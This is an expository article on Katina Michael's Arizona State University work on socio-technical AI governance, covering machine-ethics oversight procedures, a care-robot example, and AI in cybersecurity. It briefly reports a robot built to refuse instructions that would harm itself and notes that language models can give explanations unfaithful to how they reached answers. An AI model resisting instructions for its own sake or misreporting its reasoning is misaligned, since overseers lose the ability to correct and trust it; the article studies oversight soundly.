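# Katina Michael's Work at Arizona State University on the Socio-Technical Governance of AI

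## The research program at Arizona State University and its main ideas

Katina Michael studies the social, legal and ethical effects of new technologies. From 2018 to 2024 she was a professor at Arizona State University (ASU), where she and various co-authors wrote about how engineers, organizations and governments should govern artificial intelligence. Most of that writing is practical advice. It rests on the older idea that a technology forms a single "socio-technical system" with the people, organizations and rules that make it work or fail, and that nobody can judge the technology safe or harmful by examining the machine alone.

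### People and dates

Michael held her ASU post jointly in two units, the School of Computing and Augmented Intelligence and the School for the Future of Innovation in Society. The years 2018 to 2024 come from the Social Cyber Institute's *Professor Katina Michael*, a biography published by an organization of which she is a director. Some older pages, among them Arizona State University's *Katina Michael*, still list her as current faculty. They are out of date. She is now professor of Strategy, Innovation and Technology at the University of Sydney Business School, according to IEEE SSIT's *Katina Michael Biography and Abstracts* (2026). (IEEE is an international association of engineers, and SSIT is its Society on Social Implications of Technology.)

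According to CSPO's *Katina Michael*, she worked as a network engineer at the telecommunications company Nortel Networks from 1996 to 2001 and joined the University of Wollongong in Australia in 2002. Before ASU, she researched microchip implants and the satellite tracking of people, including parolees and people with dementia.

Michael's research at ASU was a loose program rather than a single project with one budget. The Museum of the Moving Image's *Katina Michael*, a biography from her ASU years, credits her with grants from research councils in the United States, Canada and Australia on subjects including biomedical implants, smart cities and AI training systems for manufacturing. From 2020 she also hosted a colloquium on public interest technology. Her writing on AI governance includes a 2019 editorial on machine ethics, the study of how a machine could itself behave ethically, and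 a research roadmap for AI in cybersecurity. The program's work on public participation includes a master's degree and a planning diagram called the ecosystem framework.

Many participants worked outside ASU. Roba Abbas, a frequent co-author, was at Wollongong, and George Roussos, who edited and wrote with both of them, was at Birkbeck College in London. Michael's ASU collaborators included Salah Hamdoun, Netra Chhetri and Nalini Chhetri, who helped her organize an IEEE symposium on technology and society that the university hosted online in November 2020.

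### The Society Policy Engineering Collective

At ASU, Michael directed the Society Policy Engineering Collective, which IEEE's *Katina Michael* abbreviates to SPEC. Arizona State University's *Society Policy Engineering Collective*, the group's own two-sentence page, describes an "interdisciplinary and justice-driven research collaborative" between the School for the Future of Innovation in Society and the university's engineering schools. The collective's stated purpose is to work on the social, political and technical implications of science and engineering through research, teaching and community engagement. The page doesn't list members, name a director or give dates.

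Arizona State University's *selected projects*, an undated list of 18 titles on a site that carries the SPEC abbreviation, adds a little more about the group's activities. Some projects are close to Michael's own subjects: the vulnerability of people who use robots and autonomous systems, the ethics of implants, and the privacy and security problems of AI that relies on blanket collection of biometric data. Others have little to do with AI, such as community-led decarbonization, experimental stem cell treatments and a project on making "activist engineering" practical. The titles are listed without researchers, methods or results, so they are evidence of the group's interests and almost nothing else.

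Around 2019 Michael had a different title, director of the Center for Engineering, Policy and Society. It appears in an author profile on The Conversation written soon after her move to Arizona, and IEEE SSIT used it when she spoke at TEDxASU that year. Two biographies on the VoiceAmerica radio site help date the change. *Dr. Katina Micheal* [sic], written before her journal launched in 2020, lists her as director of the Center, while *Dr. Katina Michael*, written once she was editing the journal, lists her as director of the Collective.

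ASU probably renamed the Center as the Collective, though this is unconfirmed. Both had the same director, the newer title replaced the older one in her biographies, and the Collective's name reuses the words "engineering", "policy" and "society". But the Center could also have closed and a new group taken its place, and neither the biographies nor the Collective's page connects the two.

It is harder to tell whether the Collective is still active. *GFL Appendices 2023* (2023), a directory from Arizona State University's Global Futures Laboratory, lists neither the Collective nor the Center among its research centers. This is weak evidence, because a group that was half in engineering might not have belonged in that directory. The Collective's page is written in the present tense but has no date, and it names no one who took over when Michael left.

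### The socio-technical idea

The term "socio-technical" comes from British coal mining. Chen and Metcalf tell the story in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a 2024 brief for the research institute Data & Society, citing a 1981 history by Eric Trist, who helped develop the idea. After the Second World War, a group of British social scientists founded the Tavistock Institute, and one of its earliest clients was a coal mine. The mine had brought in large machines that should have greatly increased the coal each worker produced, but dissatisfied miners slowed down and the gains disappeared.

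The researchers observed and interviewed the miners. Under the old method, small, stable teams had each worked their own tunnel, and the mine had paid them by the weight of coal they brought out. Each team could see at once how well it was doing and competed with the others. The new machines needed many workers together. Managers measured the output of the whole group, which hid each person's contribution, and the skills of the small team were no longer useful. The machinery itself was not faulty. The Tavistock group concluded that the mine could recover its efficiency only by treating the machines and the miners' social life as one unit, for which they coined the term "socio-technical system."

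On the Tavistock view, success or failure usually depends on how well the equipment and the people using it fit together, and an analyst who studies either one separately will miss this. This claim is stronger than the truism that technology affects society.

Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch program illustrates the point. It uses machine learning to help clinicians identify and treat sepsis, an often deadly condition that is difficult to diagnose. Chen and Metcalf summarize the 2020 findings of Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, who studied how the hospital put the program to use. The designers had built it around the diagnostic authority of physicians, but nurses and medical technicians did most of the work of operating it and interpreting its outputs. The program also changed workflows and broke unspoken rules between the professions. Staff worked out new ways of communicating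 to repair the damage, which was part of the reason the program was effective.

A hypothetical second hospital installs the same model, with the same accuracy, but gives nobody the job of acting on its warnings. Alerts go to a physician who is busy with another patient. The nurses have not been trained on the model, so they assume that a patient is safe if there is no alarm, and they check less often than before. Some patients could get treatment later than they would have without the software. A test of the model alone would miss this problem because both hospitals would get the same score.

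Chen and Metcalf turn the idea into three questions for people who have to approve or regulate such a system: what systems surround the technology, what problem it can actually solve, and what inequalities of power are at play. Asking the first question early enough at Duke would have brought the nurses into the design. The questions also extend a developer's responsibility beyond delivery if much of the danger arises in use.

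The mine and the hospital are case studies, which are good at uncovering a mechanism but poor at showing how often it decides the outcome. They support the advice to look at the surrounding organization, but they don't prove that the organization always matters more than the model. Chen and Metcalf complain that governments and AI companies often leave "sociotechnical" undefined, and they insist that the word is not a synonym for "ethical" or "good". The same complaint would apply to any ASU work that calls a system socio-technical without specifying which people and which rules affect the result.

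### Four related terms

*Responsible innovation* means considering a technology's likely effects, and who should have a say in it, while it is still being developed. Michael gives the recent example of medical technology start-ups in an abstract that IEEE SSIT published with her biography. Founders often leave ethics and law to a compliance check at the end, but she wants them to address bias, data stewardship and the allocation of responsibility while they are still making prototypes. She says companies that do this earn trust faster and grow with fewer risks, which is plausible, but the abstract gives no data to support it.

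*Co-design* is design in which the people affected help to define both the problem and the solution. Involving them in defining the problem is the more demanding part. In 2016 the US Congress required home health aides paid through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, to use an app that tracks their location and logs their activities. Chen and Metcalf report that much of an aide's work does not break down into discrete tasks, and that the aides felt burdened and watched. Asking them to comment on the finished app would at best have improved its screens. In a co-design process, the aides and the people they look after would first have helped decide whether tracking was a sensible response to worries about fraud.

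*Public interest technology* is technology designed and governed for the public's benefit, with the people it affects taking part. One obstacle is the ownership of the infrastructure it depends on. In a guest editorial co-written with Michael, Abbas, Hamdoun and colleagues (2021) observe that even in rapidly developing countries, this infrastructure usually belongs to outside actors with significant private interests, and seldom to the local community.

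*Soft law* consists of standards, codes and guidelines that shape conduct without being legally binding in themselves. Michael's example is IEEE 2089–2021, a standard for digital services that children use. It calls for developers to keep a register of risks to children so they can remove intolerable harms during design and track hazards that appear later. She argues that such standards can provide the earliest response to the "pacing problem", the tendency of products to change faster than legislation. However, a company can ignore a standard without breaking any law, unless a statute or contract makes it compulsory.

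### The journal and its place in the evidence

Much of the program's work appeared in the *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society*, a journal that Michael helped to create. *Celebrating the First Four Years of IEEE TTS* (Michael, Abbas and Roussos, 2023) traces its origin to 2016, when SSIT asked Michael, then editor of the society's magazine, to lead the proposal for a research journal. IEEE surveyed its readers in 2018, and the first issue came out in March 2020. Michael edited the journal until the end of 2025, with Abbas as co-editor-in-chief from May 2023. Roussos and the psychologist Jordan Richard Schoenherr succeeded her in January 2026, as IEEE SSIT announced in *New EIC/Co-EIC of IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society Appointed* (2025).

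The journal covers how technology and society interact, across individuals, organizations and societies. AI was a leading subject from the start. In the first four years, 36 articles had the index term "AI", one fewer than had "ethics". The journal also ran 11 special issues in that period, each on one theme and usually with guest editors. It therefore served partly to bring together people from engineering, law and social science to work on a question before anyone had much data on it.

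Much of what Michael and her co-authors published there consisted of editorials and introductions to special issues, which affects how much weight it should be given. In its launch notice, IEEE SSIT promised peer review for all submitted papers. Editors write editorials to introduce an issue or set a direction, and when the author is also the editor-in-chief, the usual separation between the writer and the person who decides on publication is missing. Michael, Abbas and Roussos count 112 articles in the first four volumes, but they include editorials and calls for papers along with original research. Their survey of the journal is also an editorial, and its description of the journal as "emerging as a leading interdisciplinary outlet globally" comes from the people who ran it.

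An editorial can contain a good argument, and a reader can check an argument without a data set. The journal's founders also set a standard for such work. Their ten "foundational pillars" include evidence from primary sources, a recognized research method, and outcomes that someone can act on. They also want theory to be tested and validated. A framework that first appears in an editorial may offer usable outcomes immediately, but it remains untested until someone applies it and reports what happened.

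The journal had an impact factor of 5.9 by July 2026, according to IEEE SSIT's *Browse Recent Transactions on Technology and Society Contents* (2026). An impact factor measures how often, on average, other researchers cite a journal's recent articles, so it does not show whether a particular proposal works either.

The same small group also appears at several stages of publication. Michael chaired the 2020 symposium at ASU, Abbas ran its technical program, and Hamdoun and the two Chhetris held other organizing posts. All five then wrote the guest editorial for the magazine issue that grew out of the symposium, together with Jumana Abu-Ghazaleh of the organization Pivot for Humanity. The articles in that issue came from symposium speakers who were invited to contribute. This is a normal way to build a young field, but when the group repeats an idea in a symposium, a magazine and a journal,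 the three appearances are not independent confirmation of it.

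## Deciding how an autonomous machine should be governed

*Machine Ethics*, the editorial to a March 2019 special issue of the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, sets out a procedure for governing machines that act without a person directing each decision. Michael wrote it with roboticist Alan Winfield of the University of the West of England, Jeremy Pitt of Imperial College London, and Vanessa Evers. Winfield's university lists the editorial as "Not Peer Reviewed", so the procedure depends on its reasoning and on the experiments the editorial cites.

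The procedure requires more of a machine that reasons about ethics than of one simply designed to avoid harm, so a developer must first decide which kind it has.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The authors sort machines into four categories that the philosopher James Moor proposed in 2006. Moor later illustrated some of them with familiar devices in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, an article for general readers.

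- An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Even a digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner arrive on time.
- An *implicit ethical agent* is a machine designed to avoid unethical outcomes, without reasoning about ethics. A cash machine pays out the right amount because its makers built in the necessary checks.
- An *explicit ethical agent* uses ethical rules, given or learned, to reason about what to do. It fits general principles to the situation and can work out a reasonable answer when two of them conflict.
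- A *full ethical agent* makes moral judgments as a normal adult does, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

Winfield and colleagues (2019) treat every non-trivial AI system as an ethical impact agent. An online shop's recommendations may do little harm, but a program that recommends loans or prison sentences can do a great deal. They want the makers of all such systems to turn them into implicit ethical agents. Moor was more ambitious and thought stopping at implicit agents was "to be content with too little". Winfield and colleagues regard explicit agents as an optional step that brings new risks. Their advice is safer for most products because a simple built-in check is easier to test than a machine that weighs principles.

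The editorial acknowledges that the boundary between implicit and explicit agents is disputed. This matters in practice because only explicit agents must go through the two most expensive steps of the procedure, which gives developers a reason to classify borderline machines as implicit. The editorial does not make anyone responsible for checking these classifications.

### The procedure

Three steps apply to any machine with an ethical impact:

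1. Carry out an ethical risk assessment, a structured search for the ethical harms the system could cause. The authors recommend BS 8611, a guide that the British Standards Institution published in 2016.
2. Redesign the system to remove or reduce those harms. This makes it an implicit ethical agent.
3. Build in secure logging of inputs, outputs and decisions, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can find out how and why the system made a particular decision.

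An explicit ethical agent needs two more:

4. Have a panel examine its ethical rules, or its training cases if it learns the rules. The panel should ideally include users, ethicists, lawyers and representatives of civil society.
5. Put the machine on probation, during which people review every ethical decision it makes, perhaps the same panel. If the probation goes well, reviewers go back to investigating only accidents and near misses.

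Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, call risk assessment the "cornerstone" of ethical governance, and it covers more than physical safety. They list deception, loss of privacy, addiction and unemployment among the societal hazards in BS 8611, a guide that also deals with commercial and environmental risks. The guide is soft law, but they point out that governments can promote a voluntary standard by requiring it in their purchasing contracts.

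### An illustration: the care robot and the drug reaction

To see how the steps work, suppose a company wants to sell care homes a robot that listens while a nurse hands out medicines, looks up each resident's record and speaks if it finds a past bad reaction. This invented case is based on a laboratory robot by Shim, Arkin and Pettinatti, which monitored a conversation between a patient and a healthcare adviser and could warn that the patient had reacted badly to a medicine before.

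The company starts with the risk assessment and asks nurses and residents to help. The robot could miss a reaction that nobody recorded, or announce a resident's medical history in front of visitors. Nurses will learn to ignore the robot if it gives too many false alarms, and they may stop checking the chart if it is nearly always right.

In the redesign, the company sends the warning to the nurse's handset instead of the loudspeaker. The message gives the date and source of the record. When the record is blank, the robot reports that it has no information, so that nobody mistakes the lack of a warning for clearance. The nurse still has to check the chart, and the robot cannot withhold a medicine.

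The log records what the robot heard, which file it opened, what it decided and whether the nurse dismissed the warning. If a resident has a reaction to penicillin after the robot gave no warning, the log shows whether the robot misheard the drug's name or found no entry in the file. Mishearing requires better speech software, while a missing entry requires better record-keeping at the home.

The robot is an implicit ethical agent until the company adds a feature that lets the robot respond to residents' wishes. One resident had a mild rash from the medicine years ago, but she wants it anyway and asks the robot to stop raising the subject. The robot now has to weigh her wishes against her safety, so the company needs a panel. The panel might decide that the robot should warn once, record the refusal and repeat the warning only if the earlier reaction was severe. If the robot learns from examples,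 the panel should examine those too, because a robot trained only on residents who understand the risk might wrongly defer to someone with advanced dementia.

In the last step, probation, the home runs the robot on one ward and the panel reviews each decision, including decisions to stay silent. The editorial does not suggest how long probation should last or how many errors are acceptable, which is a serious omission when dilemmas are rare. If reviewers check *n* independent decisions and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Three hundred faultless decisions are thus compatible with an error rate of one in a hundred, and a ward where the dilemma comes up twice a week would need almost three years to reach that many.

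Winfield and Jirotka warn that a system's behavior changes as it learns, which is likely to invalidate any earlier verification. By the same reasoning, a major software update should restart a machine's probation.

### The capsule robot study

The special issue also contained a more detailed design method, which Michael wrote with four colleagues at the University of Wollongong. *Engineering-Based Design Methodology for Embedding Ethics in Autonomous Robots* (Robertson, Abbas and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to an endoscopic capsule, which a patient swallows so that its camera can send images from the gut. It compares a capsule controlled remotely by a doctor, who decides when to stop it and when to release a drug, with a hypothetical version in which computers outside the body make those decisions.

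The method starts with co-design, in which patients, doctors, engineers, ethicists and regulators agree on what the device should do. The designers then identify which decisions are ethically significant and narrow the machine's freedom until they can show that, within those limits, it decides as well as an ethical human would. The autonomous capsule makes only two such decisions, whether to stop and whether to release medication. If it does neither, it passes through the patient.

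The next step is to analyze "exposure", the number of ways component failures can stop a system from delivering its output. E1 is the number of single failures that would stop it, and E2 is the number of pairs that would, excluding components already counted in E1. For example, a simplified capsule might need a battery, a camera and either of two receivers. Its E1 is 2, for the battery and the camera, and its E2 is 1, for the loss of both receivers. Adding a second battery would reduce E1 to 1 and raise E2 to 2. Robertson and colleagues suggest that both numbers should be zero where an autonomous machine's output is potentially life-threatening. They also want an autonomous system to have no more exposure than a human-controlled one.

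They chose to count failures because engineers often cannot justify their estimates of how likely each failure is. The drawback is that a fragile part and a very reliable one count the same. The method also defines failure as not delivering a required output, so an analyst would have to specify that output carefully. Otherwise, the count could miss a capsule that releases its drug in the wrong place.

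The authors found that the battery was a single point of failure in both capsules, so they proposed sending power from outside the body, perhaps using the same link to carry commands. They also found that the internet connection and remote diagnosis system made the autonomous capsule considerably more exposed, including to malicious attacks that its designer could not control. The doctor was another possible point of failure, since a doctor may be impaired or poorly trained. The authors describe which parts contribute to exposure but do not total the exposure for each capsule, so it is unclear whether removing the doctor would offset the exposure from the added connections.

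Robertson and colleagues call the study "conceptual in nature", and nobody built or tested a redesigned capsule. They drew on their own experience and on semiformal interviews with experts in the field, and they do not report consulting any patients. The study shows that exposure analysis can find weak points in a design on paper. It provides almost no evidence about the co-design step, which is central to the method.

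### The laboratory evidence

Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots in 2019. One was Shim's healthcare robot, and another was Michael and Susan Anderson's GenEth, a system that learns ethical principles from example cases. Winfield's own group built robots that predict the consequences of actions and intervene to keep a person, played by another robot, out of danger. Bringsjord and colleagues tested a robot that guarded a prisoner of war and had to choose whether to answer an attack with violence. Its rules were in a formal logic that allows them to be checked mathematically. Briggs and Scheutz built a robot that could refuse an instruction if it reasoned that obeying would harm it.

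The manuscript of the editorial calls GenEth's training "top-down" and the fixed rules of the other four "bottom-up". This reverses the usual meaning, in which "top-down" refers to encoding an ethical theory in software and "bottom-up" to strategies such as learning algorithms (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006, *Why Machine Ethics?*).

All five demonstrations took place in constrained laboratory settings, and the authors describe the robots' ethics as "very limited". They reasonably conclude that a minimally ethical robot is possible in principle, but the experiments could not show that such a robot would recognize an ethical problem on a busy ward.

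GenEth also provided the only figures on the quality of a machine's choices. The Andersons showed five ethicists its decisions in several areas and asked whether they would have made the same ones. Agreement ranged from 75% to 100%. The most contested question was whether a health worker should accept a patient's decision about treatment or try to change it, the same dilemma the care robot faces with the penicillin. Five people are a very small sample, and their agreement with a machine's choices does not show that patients would be better off.

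Researchers at ASU have since joined a project to develop better measures, under a contract from DARPA, the US military's research agency. ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* reports that the team will try to quantify how ethically difficult a military task is and how well an autonomous system handles it. Such a scale could supply the missing pass mark for probation, at least for military systems. Deane-Peter Baker of UNSW Canberra leads the project, and the announcement does not mention Michael.

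### Objections and replies

Some critics say that these robots are "safety plus" machines, with a slightly larger range of safe behavior but no ethics. Winfield and colleagues answer with the case of a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole. The act keeps the child safe, but it is also moral because the passer-by intends to help. They concede that a robot has no intentions, but argue that it embodies the intentions of its designers. This argument is too broad, because a railing around the hole embodies the same good intentions and nobody would call it an ethical agent.

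They have a better answer from the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who thought that Winfield's robot could attend to "one kind of moral consideration", namely consequences. The robot's behavior supports this modest claim. Winfield described his robots to the engineering magazine Create as "kind of 'safety plus'". For governance, what a machine is called matters less than whether it has to trade one person's interests against another's.

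Arnold and Scheutz object to tests like the one with the five ethicists because a panel that sees only decisions cannot tell whether the machine reached them for good reasons. A machine that was right by luck may fail in the next case, so they prefer to verify the reasoning itself. Winfield and colleagues strongly agree, which is why their procedure requires logs that explain decisions. The capsule study is hard to reconcile with this position because Michael and her co-authors propose a version of the Turing test, in which the machine's ethical decisions should be indistinguishable from a human's. Such a test is useful for finding bad decisions, but passing it should not be enough for approval.

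Cave and colleagues, also writing in the special issue, name four risks of building ethical machines:

- The machine could fail, or someone could turn it into an unethical one.
- It could marginalize other systems of values.
- Its makers could create an "artificial moral patient", a machine whose own interests count morally.
- People who rely on it could lose some of their own capacity for moral judgment.

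Winfield and colleagues take these seriously enough to doubt whether anyone should build explicitly ethical machines. Their procedure deals reasonably well with failure, through logging and probation, and a diverse panel can reduce the risk that one set of values prevails. But it has no step for machines whose own interests might matter, and it does not measure what happens to the people involved. In the care home, a reviewer could find every decision the robot made correct and never notice that the nurses had stopped thinking about the residents' wishes.

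Michael returned to the subject of human control in 2021 with *Maintaining Control Over AI*, a reply written with Abbas and Pitt to the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. Shneiderman's *Human-Centered AI*, also in Issues in Science and Technology, had argued for software that gives its users a high level of understanding and control. Michael, Abbas and Pitt agreed with him but wanted design to start with human values, and to bring in users and other affected people before settling on the technology. They wrote 26 commitments for designers, stakeholders and regulators. Designers promise to give users "ultimate control" and a means of redress, while regulators promise to introduce enforceable standards and to consider people with little or no voice.

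For the care robot, these commitments would let a nurse overrule a warning and a resident complain about it, but they would not settle who has ultimate control when the two disagree. The list states values but names no body to enforce them.

### Language models trained on written principles

In 2019 Winfield and colleagues knew of no explicit ethical agent in real-world use, and they thought such machines "neither inevitable nor imminent". That judgment is now out of date. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written constitution, and OpenAI uses a document called the Model Spec to shape its models' behavior. These models apply general principles to new situations and can give reasons for their answers, which fits Moor's description of an explicit ethical agent, a category that doesn't require consciousness. Czyszczoń (2025) examines whether Moor's categories are still useful to regulators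 in light of the European Union's AI Act.

If language models are explicit agents, all five steps should apply to them, and some already have partial counterparts. Both companies publish their principles, so anyone can criticize them. This is more open than a private panel, but the companies decide the final text, whereas a panel with real authority could reject a rule. Outsiders also see little of the training data, which the 2019 paper recommended that a panel examine whenever a machine learns its rules.

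Outside organizations test some models before release, but they mostly look for dangerous abilities and behavior, so their work is more like the risk assessment than the panel.

A company can easily store every prompt and answer, and the AI Act requires logging for systems that it classes as high-risk. But the 2019 paper also calls for investigators to be able to understand why a machine made its decision. A language model can write a convincing explanation that does not match how it produced its answer, so a stored conversation is a weaker record than a flight recorder's.

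Probation has no close counterpart for popular chatbots. They give far more answers in a day than any panel could read, and their developers may replace the models within months. Companies can review samples or use other AI systems to look for problems, but then people still don't review every ethical decision. Probation is feasible for a single use, such as a language model that advises nurses on one ward. The hospital could review all of the model's ethically significant advice for a fixed period, and start again when the developer changes the model.

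## Studying AI in cybersecurity as a socio-technical problem

Organizations also use AI to defend their computer networks, because it can check far more traffic for signs of intrusion than people could. In a 2023 editorial, Michael and several co-authors argued that managers and researchers should study these tools together with the staff, suppliers and members of the public who depend on them. That year, some of the group also helped write a ten-year research plan for the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI.

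### The paradox

Michael, Abbas and Roussos (2023), in *AI in Cybersecurity: The Paradox*, start from the fact that the same AI techniques can protect a network or harm it. Software that learns to recognize normal activity can warn defenders about exceptions, but attackers can use AI too. They can also attack the defensive software itself. If it malfunctions and nobody notices, analysts get a false sense of security.

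These tools draw on data from inside and outside the organization. Internal data includes records of who used the network and when. External data includes reports of attacks elsewhere, gathered from the public internet and from the dark web, which people can reach only with special software. The authors describe four phases in using both:

1. Understand how the organization already manages its security.
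2. Collect and combine the internal and external data.
3. Use AI to find patterns that may need attention.
4. Pass the results to the people who need them.

Their recommendations mostly concern organizational practices rather than the software itself. Security staff should take part in purchasing so that they can ask where a product comes from before the organization depends on it. Agreements with cloud providers should protect customer data. Teams should include people from outside computing and plan for scenarios that include misuse of AI. They also want risk assessments to cover individuals and households, since an attack on a large provider affects the people who rely on that provider.

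They insist that a person should stay "in the loop" in most cases. They report that some people put the detection rate of these programs at 99%, leaving 1% that a human analyst might catch. Their reference for the 99% figure is a 2007 book about a military strategist, an unlikely source. But an analyst who looks only at the program's alarms will never see the attacks it missed, so somebody also has to sample the traffic that raised no alarm or take reports from staff who notice something odd.

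The editorial ends with a second version of the paradox, in which too much AI makes a system more vulnerable and too little leaves it badly defended. This is a trade-off, and the authors don't explain how to find the right amount. They also say that a system should ideally respond to unfamiliar attacks with little or no human intervention, which is hard to reconcile with their advice about people. One way to do so is to automate responses that staff can easily reverse and require a person's approval for those that could cut off an essential service.

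### How the research roadmap was made

The plan for the Turing Institute is a white paper by Abbas, Michael, Pitt, Kathleen Vogel of ASU and the design researcher Mariana Zafeirakopoulos. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Cybersecurity* (Abbas, Michael and colleagues, 2023) combines two "perspectives", one from workshops and one from published research.

The workshop perspective came from six monthly meetings between January and June 2021, which staff of the institute and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped organize. Forty people took part. The meetings covered, in order, why the work mattered, who was affected, what technology and law could do, and possible next steps. The researchers coded the scribes' notes, chat transcripts and virtual sticky notes for agreement and disagreement, and took repetition as a sign of importance.

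The participants used an invented character named Grace to think about people at risk. She is 60, moved to London from Côte d'Ivoire in her youth, lost her job in the pandemic and has complex health needs. She increasingly relies on online shops and government services, so the group used her to explore failures in banking, health care and public support. Their discussions produced five insights, most of them about trust, participation and education. One participant said that some people live in very insecure places "and yet they feel secure", a difference that a technical measure of security would not capture.

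Grace is a useful teaching device, but she could not correct the group when it misunderstood her life. The white paper's summary mentions experts from industry and non-governmental organizations, but its methods section describes participants who mostly worked in government or academia. The authors say more people from industry and civil society should have been involved. This is a considerable weakness in a project that calls for diverse participation.

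For the literature perspective, the authors grouped selected research into five themes, from traditional computer security to supply chains and human behavior. They do not report how many works they read or how they chose them, so another team could not repeat the review.

The Turing Institute probably paid for part of the writing of the white paper. An Arizona Board of Regents grant record, *Shaping societys experience of cybersecurity and artificial intelligence*, shows $124,883 from the institute for October 2022 to February 2023, after the workshops and before the July 2023 draft, but it does not name the white paper. The US National Science Foundation lists *AI in Cybersecurity: The Paradox* under its award 1828010.

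### What the roadmap asks for

Abbas and colleagues identify ten gaps in research and practice. Several concern people, including their values, their education and the habit of treating them as the "weakest link" in security. Others concern organizations and governments, which lack maps of everyone involved, suitable regulation and models of how a failure spreads. Abbas and colleagues want researchers to study each problem at the individual, organizational and societal levels.

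The plan has three phases. Public engagement about AI and security comes first and belongs to the first five years. The second phase is to persuade funders to support research across disciplines, and in the third, everyone with a part in cybersecurity would work on redesigning systems together. Alongside the phases are five recommendations for a ten-year period:

- Teach citizens and employees practical security habits.
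- Build a "maturity model", a scale on which an organization can rate how well developed its security practices are.
- Map how the parts of the system connect at all three levels.
- Develop methods for turning principles into specific security measures.
- Keep analyzing new threats, including those from large language models.

The roadmap's most specific advice is for funders, who could write grant calls that require people from particular backgrounds for different parts of a problem. This would bring philosophers, anthropologists and psychologists into teams that might otherwise consist of engineers. The roadmap also advises researchers to publish for the public and trade readers as well as in journals. It does not assign its recommendations to named bodies or set targets, so it would be hard to judge in 2033 whether the plan had succeeded.

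### The special issue and the 2025 article

The workshops also gave rise to a special issue of the *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society* in June 2023. Mariarosaria Taddeo of the University of Oxford, Paul Jones of the Turing Institute, Abbas, Vogel and Michael wrote its guest editorial. Taddeo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Socio-Technical Ecosystem Considerations*, propose four themes for research:

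- Cybersecurity needs several disciplines, which means changing how universities train people and whom employers hire.
- Organizations need better access to current technology, because most significant breaches happen at their level.
- The social, technical and environmental parts of a system affect one another, so researchers should study them together. ("Environmental" here includes laws and other outside pressures.)
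- Human needs and values deserve more attention, from a person's ability to recognize a scam to the public interest.

Three of these five authors also wrote the roadmap, which helps to explain why the two agendas overlap.

In one of the six papers in the issue, Godage and colleagues tested an assumption behind keeping people in the loop by asking people to identify images that blended the faces of two or more individuals. According to Taddeo and colleagues, experienced observers missed many of these images, and people were generally less accurate than the four automated detectors in the study. For some tasks, a human check adds little unless the person has information that the software lacks.

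The argument appeared in the journal again in 2025 as "Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity: A Socio-Technical Framing". The publisher's listing, Technology and Society's *2025 Issues* (2025), includes it in an issue on data breaches in the cloud and lists Michael, Vogel, Pitt and Zafeirakopoulos as authors, but not Abbas. The abstract of Michael, Vogel and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity* (2025) repeats most of the roadmap's summary almost word for word. It leaves out the workshops and mentions no new data or trial, so the article's main contribution seems to be adding the argument to the research literature.

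### An example: suspicious logins at a hospital

Suppose a hospital adopts an AI tool that flags suspicious logins. The standard checklist covers *confidentiality*, *integrity* and *availability*. For confidentiality, the hospital checks whether the tool keeps outsiders away from patient records, and who can read the login histories it collects. For integrity, it checks whether anyone could change the records or the tool's settings without permission. For availability, it checks whether authorized staff can still log in when they need to.

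The socio-technical questions start from the people involved:

| Group | Added question | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Whom will the tool flag most often, and who has time to check? | Whether to lock a nurse's account automatically or call the ward first |
| Suppliers | Who maintains the tool, and will they explain its alarms? | Whether to sign the contract without notice of changes to the model |
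| Patients | What help will people need if an intruder opens their records? | Whether to offer a telephone line as well as an online notice |
| Regulators | Who must report a breach, and how closely may the hospital monitor staff? | How long to keep login histories, and who is responsible for reporting |

Even an accurate detection tool can create a lot of work for staff. If two of 20,000 daily logins were by intruders, a tool that caught 99% of intrusions but wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate logins would raise about 202 alarms a day, 200 of them false. Checking them all at five minutes each would take nearly 17 hours. Nurses who cover extra night shifts might set off many of the alarms because their hours are irregular, and few people are on duty at night to clear them.

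The hospital could let the tool lock office accounts immediately, but not accounts that staff use to treat patients. For those, an analyst would phone the ward, and a clinician could keep emergency access, which someone would review afterwards. The hospital would also have to pay for a night analyst or accept a less sensitive tool.

### Does the approach lead to different decisions?

A careful manager would reach some of these decisions with the checklist alone. Availability, for example, already covers the nurse who cannot open a medication record. Broader security standards also cover much more than the three words. *Rethinking the Human–Technical Split in Cybersecurity*, a conference paper, criticizes two widely used standards, ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, for placing "technical controls" and "human factors" in parallel categories. The socio-technical approach is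 most useful for problems that involve both categories. The hospital's problem appears only when someone considers the 1% false alarm rate, a technical figure, together with the night roster, a staffing matter.

Other parts of the approach only add to the list of concerns. The roadmap's call for "equal emphasis" on the social and environmental sides doesn't help a manager decide whether to lock an account when doing so would protect one patient's privacy but delay another's treatment. A hospital could make the method more useful by noting beside each question which decision the answer might change and who will make that decision. It could then drop any question whose answer wouldn't change a decision.

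Nobody appears to have published an application or evaluation of the roadmap itself. The nearest test is a case study that applied the same body of theory to a large international financial organization. In *We Really Need the Help of AI* (2025; journal publication 2026), Slavova and Zhauniarovich asked why security analysts there made little use of the AI tools they had been given. They interviewed six analysts, six data scientists and three leaders.

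Some of the analysts' reasons for not using the models were technical, such as poor data and too many false alarms. But analysts also feared for their jobs, did not understand how the models reached their results, and hesitated to admit in formal meetings that they were not using them. One analyst had learned of a model only when it was ready. A more accurate model would not have solved these problems. The study's proposed remedies include career mentoring for analysts and a go-between to collect their honest feedback. In the hospital, this would mean involving the security desk before buying the tool.

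This is reasonable evidence that a socio-technical study can lead to different decisions. It does not show that the decisions work, because Slavova and Zhauniarovich did not test the remedies, and they describe their causal links as logical rather than proven. They also cite a simulation of intrusion detection in which performance was 33% with full automation, 35% when the software deferred some cases to people, and 87% when people and software explored the cases together. If that holds outside a simulation, how people and software divide the work matters far more than whether a person is involved.

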